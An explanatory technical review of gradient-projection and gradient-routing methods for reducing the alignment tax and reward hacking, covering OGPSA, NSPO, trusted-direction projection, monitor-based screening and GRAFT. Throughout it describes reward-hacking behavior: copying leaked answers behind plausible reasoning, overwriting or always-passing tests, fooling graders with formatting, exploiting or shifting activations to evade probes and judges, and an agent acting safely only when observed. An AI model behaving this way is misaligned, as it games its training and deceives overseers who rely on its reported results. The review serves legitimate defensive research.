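Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats part of this tax as ordinary forgetting. Its method, OGPSA, computes one loss gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones, then projects every safety gradient to be orthogonal to both. The protected subspace has only two dimensions, but the trainer recomputes it every 30 steps in supervised training and every five steps in DPO.

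The researchers trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, with supervised training followed by DPO. The table shows five of their ten benchmarks, with higher scores better throughout:

| Score (%) | Qwen2.5-7B before | Safety training | With OGPSA | Llama3.1-8B before | Safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
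| Refusing toxic requests (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

OGPSA restored nearly all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions, with little reduction in safety. It restored more than half of the instruction-following ability Llama had lost, but Llama refused considerably fewer toxic requests.

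The summary score makes the method look better than these results do. Sun and colleagues report that the average gain rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. These figures match an average of each benchmark's percentage change from the original model, which gives much more weight to tests with very low starting scores. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 points of improvement. For Llama it adds about 15.8 points, more than the total improvement of 13.2, so the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse on this measure. The paper also gives no error bars. The recovery in instruction following is better evidence for the method than this average.

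### Refreshing two directions

The ablations are strong evidence that protected gradients go out of date. When the researchers computed the two directions once and never refreshed them during DPO, Qwen scored 1.50% on SimpleQA, about the same as the 1.57% it scored with no protection. Refreshing them every ten steps raised the score to 2.91%, and every five steps to 3.35%. The whole run lasted only about 78 steps (10,000 examples in batches of 128). In supervised training, the score was 1.02% with fixed directions and 3.61% with directions refreshed every 30 steps.

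With more frequent refreshing, every two steps, the instruction-following score fell to 59.9%, below the 63.2% reached without projection, while resistance to jailbreaks rose from 63.6% to 80.6%. It isn't clear why a projection that removes capability directions would improve safety this much.

The choice of reference examples also mattered in DPO. Protecting only the gradient on helpful answers left SimpleQA at 1.94%, while protecting only the gradient on truthful answers raised it to 3.17%. Combining both sets into a single gradient worked for SimpleQA but gave an instruction-following score of 61.0%, compared with 63.4% for two separate directions. In supervised training, the combined gradient did about as well as the separate ones.

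When 200 grade-school mathematics problems replaced both reference sets, the SimpleQA score still recovered in supervised training, from 0.79% to 3.44%, even though the new set contained no factual questions of that kind. This seems to contradict the finding that protection stays close to the probe examples. The safety data may have made the model too quick to refuse or hedge, in which case any examples of direct answers might protect against this, whatever their subject.

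OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain supervised safety training. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes and lowered Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks from 90.5% to 70.4%, while OGPSA kept it at 87.4%. This replay baseline used as much general data as safety data, so a smaller share of general data might have weakened safety less.

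### A null-space method in reinforcement learning

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, bring the preserving use of projection to reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, changes GRPO in four steps:

1. Before training, it runs 1,000 general examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and records the inputs to each linear layer as the columns of a matrix $K$.
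2. Like Adam-NSCL, it finds the directions that those inputs hardly use, here the ones with singular values of $KK^\top$ below 0.0005.
3. At every training step, it projects each layer's gradient onto those directions.
4. It removes the KL penalty that GRPO normally includes.

NSPO never refreshes the subspace. This is easier to justify than keeping OGPSA's two gradients fixed, because null-space protection doesn't depend on small steps. But the proof covers only an exact null space and the stored inputs, so the paper's claim that NSPO provably preserves the model's core abilities is too strong.

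A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, supplied the reward on about 11,000 training prompts. The attack success rates below give the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, so lower is better:

| | Llama3-8B before | With NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B before | With NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench attack success | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
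| ALERT attack success | 3.8% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.6% | 27.1% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Both models became safer and kept almost all of their general ability. The starting models were already fairly safe, with attack success rates below 10% on at least five of the seven safety benchmarks, so most of the room for improvement was on SORRY-Bench.

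The most useful ablation compared NSPO with ordinary GRPO. Without a KL penalty or a projection, GRPO made the models safer but significantly reduced their general abilities. Adding the KL penalty preserved those abilities, but safety improved much less. NSPO improved safety and preserved general abilities, which is good evidence that projection can help in reinforcement learning.

Niu and colleagues' comparison with GRPO doesn't show that projection beats every KL penalty. GRPO's penalty applies to the safety prompts, where the model has to change its answers. A fairer baseline would apply the penalty to separate general prompts, much as the seven-method comparison did with its good answers. Niu and colleagues also give the penalty's strength as 0.1 in the text but 0.001 in their list of settings, so it's hard to tell how strong the baseline was.

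The exact choice of subspace made little difference. Qwen's score on grade-school mathematics stayed between 81.2% and 82.2% as the threshold rose from 0.0005 to 0.05. Building the subspace from code, mathematics or general text alone worked about as well as using a mixture. The researchers recommend mixed data and a moderate threshold, but most of these differences are no larger than the margin of error, so a rough subspace may be enough.

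NSPO also adds little training time or memory. A training step for Llama took 84.8 seconds, compared with 81.2 seconds for GRPO with no protection and 108.5 seconds with a KL penalty, which requires running a frozen copy of the model. Peak memory rose from 68.7 to 72.1 gigabytes.

Neither this study nor the one on OGPSA measured how often the trained models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the safety gains could therefore come from the models refusing too many requests, which tests of mathematics and general knowledge would not detect.

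### Preserving honest work doesn't block an exploit

These experiments protect behavior that the model already has, so a developer can sample refusals or correct solutions before training and compute their gradients. The developer can't do this for an exploit that the model hasn't discovered yet, because there are no examples to sample.

A safety reward also pays nothing extra for getting arithmetic wrong, whereas a flawed reward keeps paying for an exploit.

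SafeGrad comes closest to blocking, because the harmful examples directly train the model to comply with dangerous requests. But those examples form a fixed dataset that the safety examples closely match, and the harmful prompts are easy to distinguish from the film reviews the customer wants the model to classify. In reward hacking, by contrast, the exploit and the honest solution are answers to the same prompt, and the model can find new exploits as it trains.

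Preserving honest solutions therefore doesn't stop an exploit from spreading. Suppose a model solves a set of programming problems honestly in 30% of attempts, exploits the tests in 1%, and fails in the other 69%. Training could turn every failure into an exploit, raising the exploit rate to 70%, and still satisfy the projection's constraint throughout because honest solutions would stay at 30%.

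A KL penalty on the same problems would limit this change, but it would also make it harder to turn the failures into honest solutions, which is the purpose of the training.

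## Has projection reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

Projection has delayed reward hacking in one reinforcement learning experiment, where a language model could exploit a single loophole. Deng and colleagues confined the updates to directions learned from clean data, and the model kept solving math problems honestly for longer than an unprotected model did. It's unclear whether the choice of directions caused the delay or the model learned everything more slowly. Niu and colleagues also projected reinforcement learning gradients, but to preserve general abilities rather than to block an exploit.

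### Gradients from sampled answers

The reward can't reinforce an exploit until the model samples one. If the exploit appears in one answer in 100,000 and each update uses 2,048 answers, the model samples it about once in 49 updates. Once the reward has reinforced it, later batches are likely to contain more examples of it. In reinforcement learning, the share of bad examples can rise from almost nothing to almost everything within a few dozen updates, whereas in a supervised dataset it stays the same throughout training.

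In Wu and Tang's programming runs, the models took a less direct path to reward hacking. They tried to rewrite the tests from the first update, but most attempts failed because their own code couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten updates they switched to legitimate solutions, and after about 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed. Hacking then became dominant, and this happened sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. With easier problems, Phi never returned to hacking, though Llama did.

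A projection that slows learning of the intended task could therefore make reward hacking more likely, because the model would still rarely earn reward by solving the task honestly. To reduce hacking, the projection has to slow learning of the exploit more than learning of the task.

Sampling also makes the gradients noisy. Even if the true training gradient is orthogonal to a blocked direction, noise gives about half the batches a harmful component, and a one-sided rule that removes only those components will overcorrect, as described earlier. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in methods that combine noisy gradients using weights calculated from those same gradients. The combined gradient is biased, and training may not converge to the best solution. Larger samples reduce the bias.

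### Where the updates go

Reinforcement learning also changes different weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with the versions they started from. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. Many of the unchanged weights had received updates too small to register in the 16-bit format that stores them. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

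Most of the weights that changed were not among those that contribute most to a matrix's leading singular directions. Rounding may explain part of this pattern, because the weights that contribute most tend to be large, and a larger number needs a larger update before its stored value changes.

Zhu and colleagues' training experiments are stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning went worst when they trained only the half of the weights most important to the leading directions. Training the less important weights plus the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, worked nearly as well as training all of them. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the leading directions, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning methods designed for supervised training may not transfer to reinforcement learning.

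In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured individual updates instead of the total change. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 94% of each update's squared size lay outside the leading directions on both the input and output sides. The share inside those directions sometimes jumped, and accuracy often declined afterward.

The 94% average is hard to interpret without knowing how many directions the researchers counted. Their method protects eight on each side. If they also used eight for the measurement, 99.6% of a random change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would fall outside those directions, so 94% would mean that more of the updates fell within the leading directions than expected by chance.

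Zhu and colleagues examined five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the starting model. An exploit probably changes many of the same weights as a legitimate skill, so a projection needs directions derived from examples of one or the other to tell them apart.

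### Trusted-direction projection

Deng and colleagues started from a finding in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025). Cai, Cao and colleagues took the SVD of the total weight change from reinforcement learning, kept only the leading direction in each matrix, and scaled it up to the size of the full change. The resulting models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning problems. The leading direction also developed almost linearly during training. Supervised fine-tuning showed neither pattern.

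Deng and colleagues then tested whether this direction stays the same when a model learns to hack. They compared the leading output direction at step 20 with the one at step 80. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with a loophole. In a few layers of the hacking model, the similarity fell below 0.1.

They interpret this as drift away from the model's natural learning path. But the comparison doesn't show that turning is specific to hacking. The hacking model learned a new behavior between the two checkpoints, and a model that switched to a different honest task might turn just as sharply.

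Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, begins with a small number of supervised steps on clean data. It takes the SVD of the resulting change in each weight matrix and keeps the $K$ leading output directions as the columns of $U$, along with their singular values $\sigma_i$. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G, \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma_j}$$

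The product $UU^\top G$ would be an ordinary projection onto the trusted directions. The weights $\alpha_i$ are larger for the directions that changed most during the clean steps.

The method restricts what a layer's update can write, but not which inputs trigger it. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for the text of a problem and one for a leaked answer, and two outputs, of which only the first is trusted. If the gradient is

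$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{then} \quad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2 in the top row remains, so the layer can still learn to respond to the leaked answer, but only along the trusted output. The directions that help a model write a correct answer may also help it write a copied one.

### Results with a leaked answer

The loophole comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). Each mathematics problem begins with its correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A model can copy the answer and still write plausible reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning often miss the hack.

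Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 of these problems, sampling eight answers to each. They held out 1,498 problems for validation and evaluation. The true reward is the model's score when the loophole is closed:

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
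| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, every model trained without the projection had lost all ability to solve the problems honestly, while the projected models had lost almost none. That gap is far too large to be sampling error, but the differences between ranks could be, since chance alone can produce gaps of about 0.03 on 1,498 problems with one answer each. Deng and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

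The projection delayed hacking but did not rule it out. With rank 1, the proxy reward took more than 400 steps to reach the level that ordinary training reached in about 50, and it may never have reached it. With ranks 5 and 10, it reached that level at about step 200. Deng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a low rank suppresses hacking more strongly and a high rank restricts learning less.

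The batch settings suggest that the table stops just before the higher-rank runs began reward hacking. If the batch size counts answers, each update used 2,048 answers to 256 problems, and one pass through the data took about 95 updates. Two passes would end near step 190. A third pass might have shown much lower true rewards for ranks 5 and 10.

A high true reward also doesn't prove that a model has stopped cheating, because the model could solve problems honestly when there is no leak and copy the answer when there is one. Wang and colleagues test for copying directly by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model fails. Deng and colleagues report only the proxy and true rewards. The slower rise in proxy reward suggests less copying, but the test with wrong answers would measure it better.

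### Could slower learning explain the delay?

Ordinary training also reached a true reward of 0.505 before it collapsed. If the projection slowed all learning fivefold, a model trained with it would be about where the ordinary model was at step 38 when it reached step 190, before the proxy reward leveled off. Its true reward could still be near the peak, even if the trusted directions had nothing to do with honesty. In Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's experiments, described earlier, changing the learning rate alone could considerably shift when hacking began.

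The projection probably slows learning a great deal. In a layer with 2,048 outputs, a random direction contains on average 0.05% of the gradient's squared length. The trusted directions should contain more, but Deng and colleagues don't report how much.

The weights $\alpha_i$ shrink the gradient further. With singular values of 5, 3 and 2, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the gradient has a squared length of 1 along each of the three corresponding directions, an ordinary projection would make 3 units of progress per unit of learning rate, while the weighted one would make $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1$. A rank-1 projection would make the same progress, because its single weight is always 1. Since the weights add up to 1, a higher rank averages progress over more directions instead of adding to it.

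This makes the trade-off between ranks puzzling. With plain gradient descent, the model would learn faster at ranks 5 and 10 than at rank 1 only if the reinforcement learning gradient were stronger along the later trusted directions than along the leading one. Adam could also explain the difference, since it tends to cancel any partial shrinking of the gradient, but Deng and colleagues don't name the optimizer.

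Two controls would help test whether the trusted directions matter. One would replace them with a random subspace of the same rank, with the same weights. The other would use ordinary training at a lower learning rate, with the models compared once they have made equal progress on honest problems. If the trusted directions delayed hacking longer than both controls, that would be good evidence that they do matter.

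Yang and colleagues used similar controls to study training stability. They took a single update from step 150 of a run on tool use and varied how much of it lay in the leading directions, while keeping each layer's update the same size. Accuracy fell as they increased that share and rose when they removed it entirely. Adding the same amount in a random subspace lowered accuracy much less, so the harm came from the leading directions and not just from the size of the change.

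The full method keeps every update perpendicular to the eight leading directions on each side. It beat the best competing method by 1.0 to 2.4 points in all six combinations of model and task, and LoRA of the same rank without the constraint always did worse. The full method was not tested with a loophole the model could exploit.

It's also unclear how well supervised training steps identify directions for reinforcement learning. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, a 2026 comparison of training methods, measured angles between the ten leading output directions from supervised fine-tuning and those from GRPO on previously collected answers. The closest directions in the two subspaces were typically 18.5° apart and the farthest 76°. The two methods therefore share some output directions, but a rank-10 subspace from supervised training would miss part of what GRPO learns.

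The weights from which reinforcement learning starts may also matter. *GRRR* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, its changes are nearly orthogonal to the supervised ones. The changes are much better aligned when both methods start separately from the same base model. Deng and colleagues don't say whether reinforcement learning continued from the warmed-up weights or returned to the original ones. If it continued, the trusted directions might contain little of what reinforcement learning would normally change, and the projection would mainly slow learning.

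Directions from one subject may also not work in another. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning updates for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. A developer might therefore need clean data for every kind of task in the training mix. With that much clean data, they could also run reinforcement learning on the clean problems alone, which would be a natural baseline.

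Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary. It covers one model with three billion parameters and one loophole, which is present in every problem and can be found just by noticing a number. They say that updating the trusted directions during training has given positive early results. Updating would let the model learn more, but directions taken from a run in which the model had begun to hack would include the exploit.

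### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization needs neither clean data nor examples of the exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, odd formatting might fool a language model that grades answers, while a slightly different format would not. On a flatter peak, the proxy reward is more likely to agree with the true one.

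To steer training toward flat regions, they penalize the squared length of the gradient $g$. The gradient of half that squared length is $Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing $H$ is impractical for a language model, but a second gradient at slightly shifted weights gives a good estimate of the product:

$$Hg \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon g) - g}{\varepsilon}$$

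The optimizer adds a multiple of this vector to the ordinary gradient. In the mathematics runs, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The method did well in their tests. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with another small model grading the answers. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

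| Model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the smaller model learned to fool the grader by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew longer as this hacking began, so a sudden increase in gradient length might serve as a warning. Gradient regularization also worked better than a KL penalty when the reward came from a model trained on human-style preferences.

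In Deng and colleagues' experiment, however, gradient regularization only slowed the collapse. One reason may be that copying a leaked answer lies in a flat region of the reward. The same simple rule works on every problem, so small changes to the weights may hardly affect it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor a flat region where the proxy reward is wrong, although they didn't see this happen. Deng and colleagues also don't report tuning the regularization strength, whereas Ackermann and colleagues tuned it in their preference experiments.

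Ackermann and colleagues estimate sharpness by shifting the weights in 32 random ways and measuring how far the reward falls. Applying that test to the leaked-answer model would show whether the reward is flat around its exploit.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably stop models from exploiting this loophole either. Wang and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model rose similarly whether or not a model was hacking. Deng and colleagues used a weak KL penalty in all their runs, and ordinary training still collapsed.

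### Methods that need a second reward

Other projection methods for reinforcement learning start with a separate signal for each goal. Gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, looks for a step that improves every reward. It divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its own length and finds the shortest weighted average of the results:

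$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert^p} \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves all the rewards at once. Otherwise, a small step along it improves each of them. For the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ without rescaling ($p = 0$), the shortest average is $(0, 1)$, which improves both rewards at a rate of 1. With $p = 1$, it is about $(0.12, 0.51)$, and the rates are 0.87 and 0.39. Rescaling thus gives a larger share of the progress to the reward with the longer gradient, which Li and colleagues take to be the one with more left to learn.

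The GAPO experiments used Mistral-7B, with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one dataset, training for helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score from 2.3 to 9.5 but lowered the harmlessness score from 1.8 to −11.8. GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, compared with 7.3 and 5.9 without rescaling. To save memory, GAPO computes the weights from the last layer's gradients only, so it can miss conflicts in earlier layers.

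Conflicts between rewards may be too rare for projection to matter much. Fang and colleagues recorded these conflicts while training Qwen3-4B for helpfulness and harmlessness with ORPG, which, as described earlier, mostly rebalances gradients that already agree. ORPG applied projection in an average of 6.5% of updates. When they used PCGrad's projection without the rebalancing, the two gradients never conflicted, so the updates were the same as if the gradients had simply been added together.

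Projection mattered more when the model was trained for both correct mathematics and short answers. ORPG gives correctness priority here, so when the two gradients conflict, it leaves the correctness gradient unchanged and removes only the opposing part of the length gradient. The model became slightly more accurate while using 19% fewer tokens. Without the conflict rule, accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Three other methods shortened answers further but reduced accuracy by about five to six points.

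Gu and colleagues had earlier applied projection to simulated robots that earn reward for moving and receive a separate penalty for unsafe behavior, such as going too fast or falling. Their method, PCRPO, sets a band around the permitted penalty. Above the band it trains only for safety, and below the band only for reward. Inside the band it uses both gradients and, if they conflict, uses projection to remove the part of each that opposes the other. On a walking robot and one learning to stand up, PCRPO earned more reward with lower penalties than a method that switches abruptly between the two goals.

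When the cost is above the band, PCRPO reverses harm instead of only preventing more, much like the penalty described earlier that applies only after an exploit has become more likely. But PCRPO needs a measured cost, and an unknown exploit doesn't have one. A monitor could supply the cost, but only for the hacks it detects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* found the same limit with reward penalties. If a monitor reliably detected every hack, a developer could subtract the cost from the reward, and projection would have to work better than that to be worth using.

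ORPG's priority rule might let developers counter reward hacking without having to detect it. They could prioritize the reward on a small set of problems without loopholes, and remove any part of the flawed reward's gradient that conflicts with the prioritized reward's gradient. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, this might have kept the true reward from falling to zero, because hacking destroyed the model's ability to solve problems honestly. But it might not stop a model from copying leaked answers.

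## Is it better to divert unwanted gradients than to delete them?

In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, confining updates to trusted directions delayed reward hacking but left the reward for the exploit in place, as does any method that only deletes part of a gradient. The alternative is to divert the gradient so that the model learns the exploit in a part of the network that the developer removes before release. Turner (2024) describes this strategy in a short talk, *Gradient Routing*: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

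Diversion could reduce the pressure to find new exploits. In the earlier GRPO example, a cheating answer got an advantage of +2.6 because the other seven answers in its group failed. If those seven had used a known exploit that earns the same reward, a new exploit would have got an advantage of zero. But an honest solution would also have got an advantage of zero in that group, so a model that always cheats stops learning the intended task.

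### Dropping whole answers

The coarsest way to delete an unwanted gradient is to drop the whole answer from the update. This removes everything the answer would have taught, including what a projection along a few directions would keep. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) call this screening. In *Steering RL Training*, they compared it with subtracting a penalty from the reward of flagged answers, using the programming environment described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that contains the tests.

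Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. Without a defense, hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained model hacked in 79% of evaluations. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. The researchers attribute the rise to related behavior, in which answers overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so the monitor didn't count them as hacks and they still earned reward. Deleting every gradient from a successful hack therefore still leaves gradients that lead to hacking.

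Screening was also less reliable with imperfect monitors. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. When a monitor drops more than half of the answers, the few hacks it misses have much more influence on the update. But at equal monitor accuracy, screening kept coding ability 2.3 percentage points higher, probably because dropping an honest answer by mistake does less harm than penalizing it.

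A penalty can fail if it is too small. In this environment, a correct answer earned 3.5 and a wrong but properly formatted one earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that misses 10% of hacks, the average reward for a hack is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

This is still more than the reward for a failed attempt, and one run with such a monitor ended in frequent hacking. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also increase the punishment for honest answers that are wrongly flagged.

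These results came from three runs per setting. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs per setting and found that penalties based on more realistic monitors failed in most runs. One monitor was a language model judge. Models trained against it more often explained their code afterward or printed labeled test results, and the judge was more likely to miss hacks accompanied by either. The other monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Models first exploited the probe's existing errors, then shifted their activations to lower its score.

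Screening prevented that shift in activations, but some models still hacked by exploiting errors the probe made from the start. With the judge, screening had no benefit. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore matters less than whether its errors form a pattern that training can exploit.

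### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control which data changes which part of a network. The network computes its output as usual. The method intervenes in the backward pass, which computes the gradient by working back from the loss through each component. If component $v$ feeds into components $u$, the altered gradient for training example $i$ is

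$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The factors $\alpha$ form a mask. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. Because the mask depends on the example, the developer can let one kind of data change only certain neurons.

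To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train on all the data, but on examples labeled as unwanted, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the added neurons, then train briefly on wanted data to repair any damage.

The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They treated the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When all of the unwanted stories were labeled, filtering them out produced the model that was slowest to relearn them. When some were unlabeled, routing removed more of the model's knowledge of the unwanted stories than filtering did, but the model performed somewhat worse on the other stories.

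### Absorption

Routing can outperform filtering only if it also affects unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, labeled examples first create features in the removable part of the network that are useful for the whole unwanted behavior. Those features then help the model predict related unlabeled examples, which reduces the error on those examples and leaves the rest of the network with less to learn from them.

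Features that already exist can also attract further learning. Suppose a removable part and a permanent part each contribute to a behavior, and each contribution is the product of two weights, one that detects a situation and one that acts on it. Routing has raised the removable part's weights to 1 and 1, while the permanent part's are still 0.1 and 0.1. Each weight's gradient equals the other weight in its pair, so an unlabeled example produces gradients of $(1, 1)$ for the removable part and $(0.1, 0.1)$ for the permanent part. A small step along these gradients increases the removable part's contribution 100 times as much as the permanent part's, so about 99% of the new learning goes to the part that the developer will delete.

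Cloud and colleagues tested absorption by training a model so that the word "California" could change only one dimension of its residual stream. After training, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also closely aligned with that dimension, though the researchers had not routed them. Absorption seems to require the removable part to be active on unlabeled data. A competing method that switched on its removable part only for labeled forest stories failed unless every forest story was labeled.

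Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, on a small grid with a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but the trainer could see only in some episodes which one it had reached, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost only when observed.

With routing, each observed episode trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, while the other episodes trained the network as usual. When 5% of the squares were observed, an agent using only its diamond module did about as well as an ordinarily trained agent with six times as much observation.

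### Selective masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues block gradients partway through the network, which also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers. Selective gradient masking computes every gradient normally and then sets those for the permanent weights to zero. It divides the data into three groups:

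| Training data | Removable part while computing the answer | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled unwanted | On | Removable only |
| Labeled wanted | Off | Permanent only |
| Unlabeled | On | Both |

The researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories and then removed the models' Spanish ability. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabeled information had leaked into the permanent weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

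Spanish is easy to separate from English because so much of its vocabulary is distinct. Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia was a harder test, and masking still gave a better trade-off than filtering, though it slowed general learning by about 6%. Reward hacks may be even harder to separate from honest solutions, since the two can be nearly identical Python programs.

Shilov and colleagues also found that, relative to the size of the weights, unlabeled Spanish text produced larger gradients in the removable weights than in the permanent ones, as absorption predicts. But Spanish and English text produced gradients of similar size in the permanent weights, so gradient size alone doesn't explain the low leakage.

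Anthropic later developed a related method called GRAM, which trains a separate removable module for each category of dual-use data, such as biology.

### GRAFT in reinforcement learning

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies routing to reward hacking in language models. Its method, GRAFT, works in five steps:

1. The trainer freezes the model and adds two sets of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter.
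2. With both adapters on, the model answers prompts in the flawed environment, and a monitor flags some answers as hacks.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength, which keeps the total push toward the hack about the same.
4. Meanwhile, the model answers prompts in a separate "anchor" environment without loopholes. Only the retain adapter is on, and only it learns.
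5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The monitor affects where in the model learning happens but doesn't change the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it. GRAFT does change how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose a group has four flagged hacks, one honest success and three failures, and the hacks and the success each get a reward of 1. The group's average reward is 0.625, so before scaling, the honest success would get an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625. The retain adapter would learn mostly from failures. GRAFT instead subtracts the average reward of the unflagged answers, 0.25, which gives the honest success +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

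GRAFT also uses the original gradient in Adam's average of squared gradients, as in the repair by Hu and colleagues, so that Adam doesn't cancel the changes in strength.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles, in which the model returns a solution and the code that tests it. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that each number was used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught every always-passing test but none of the other cheats.

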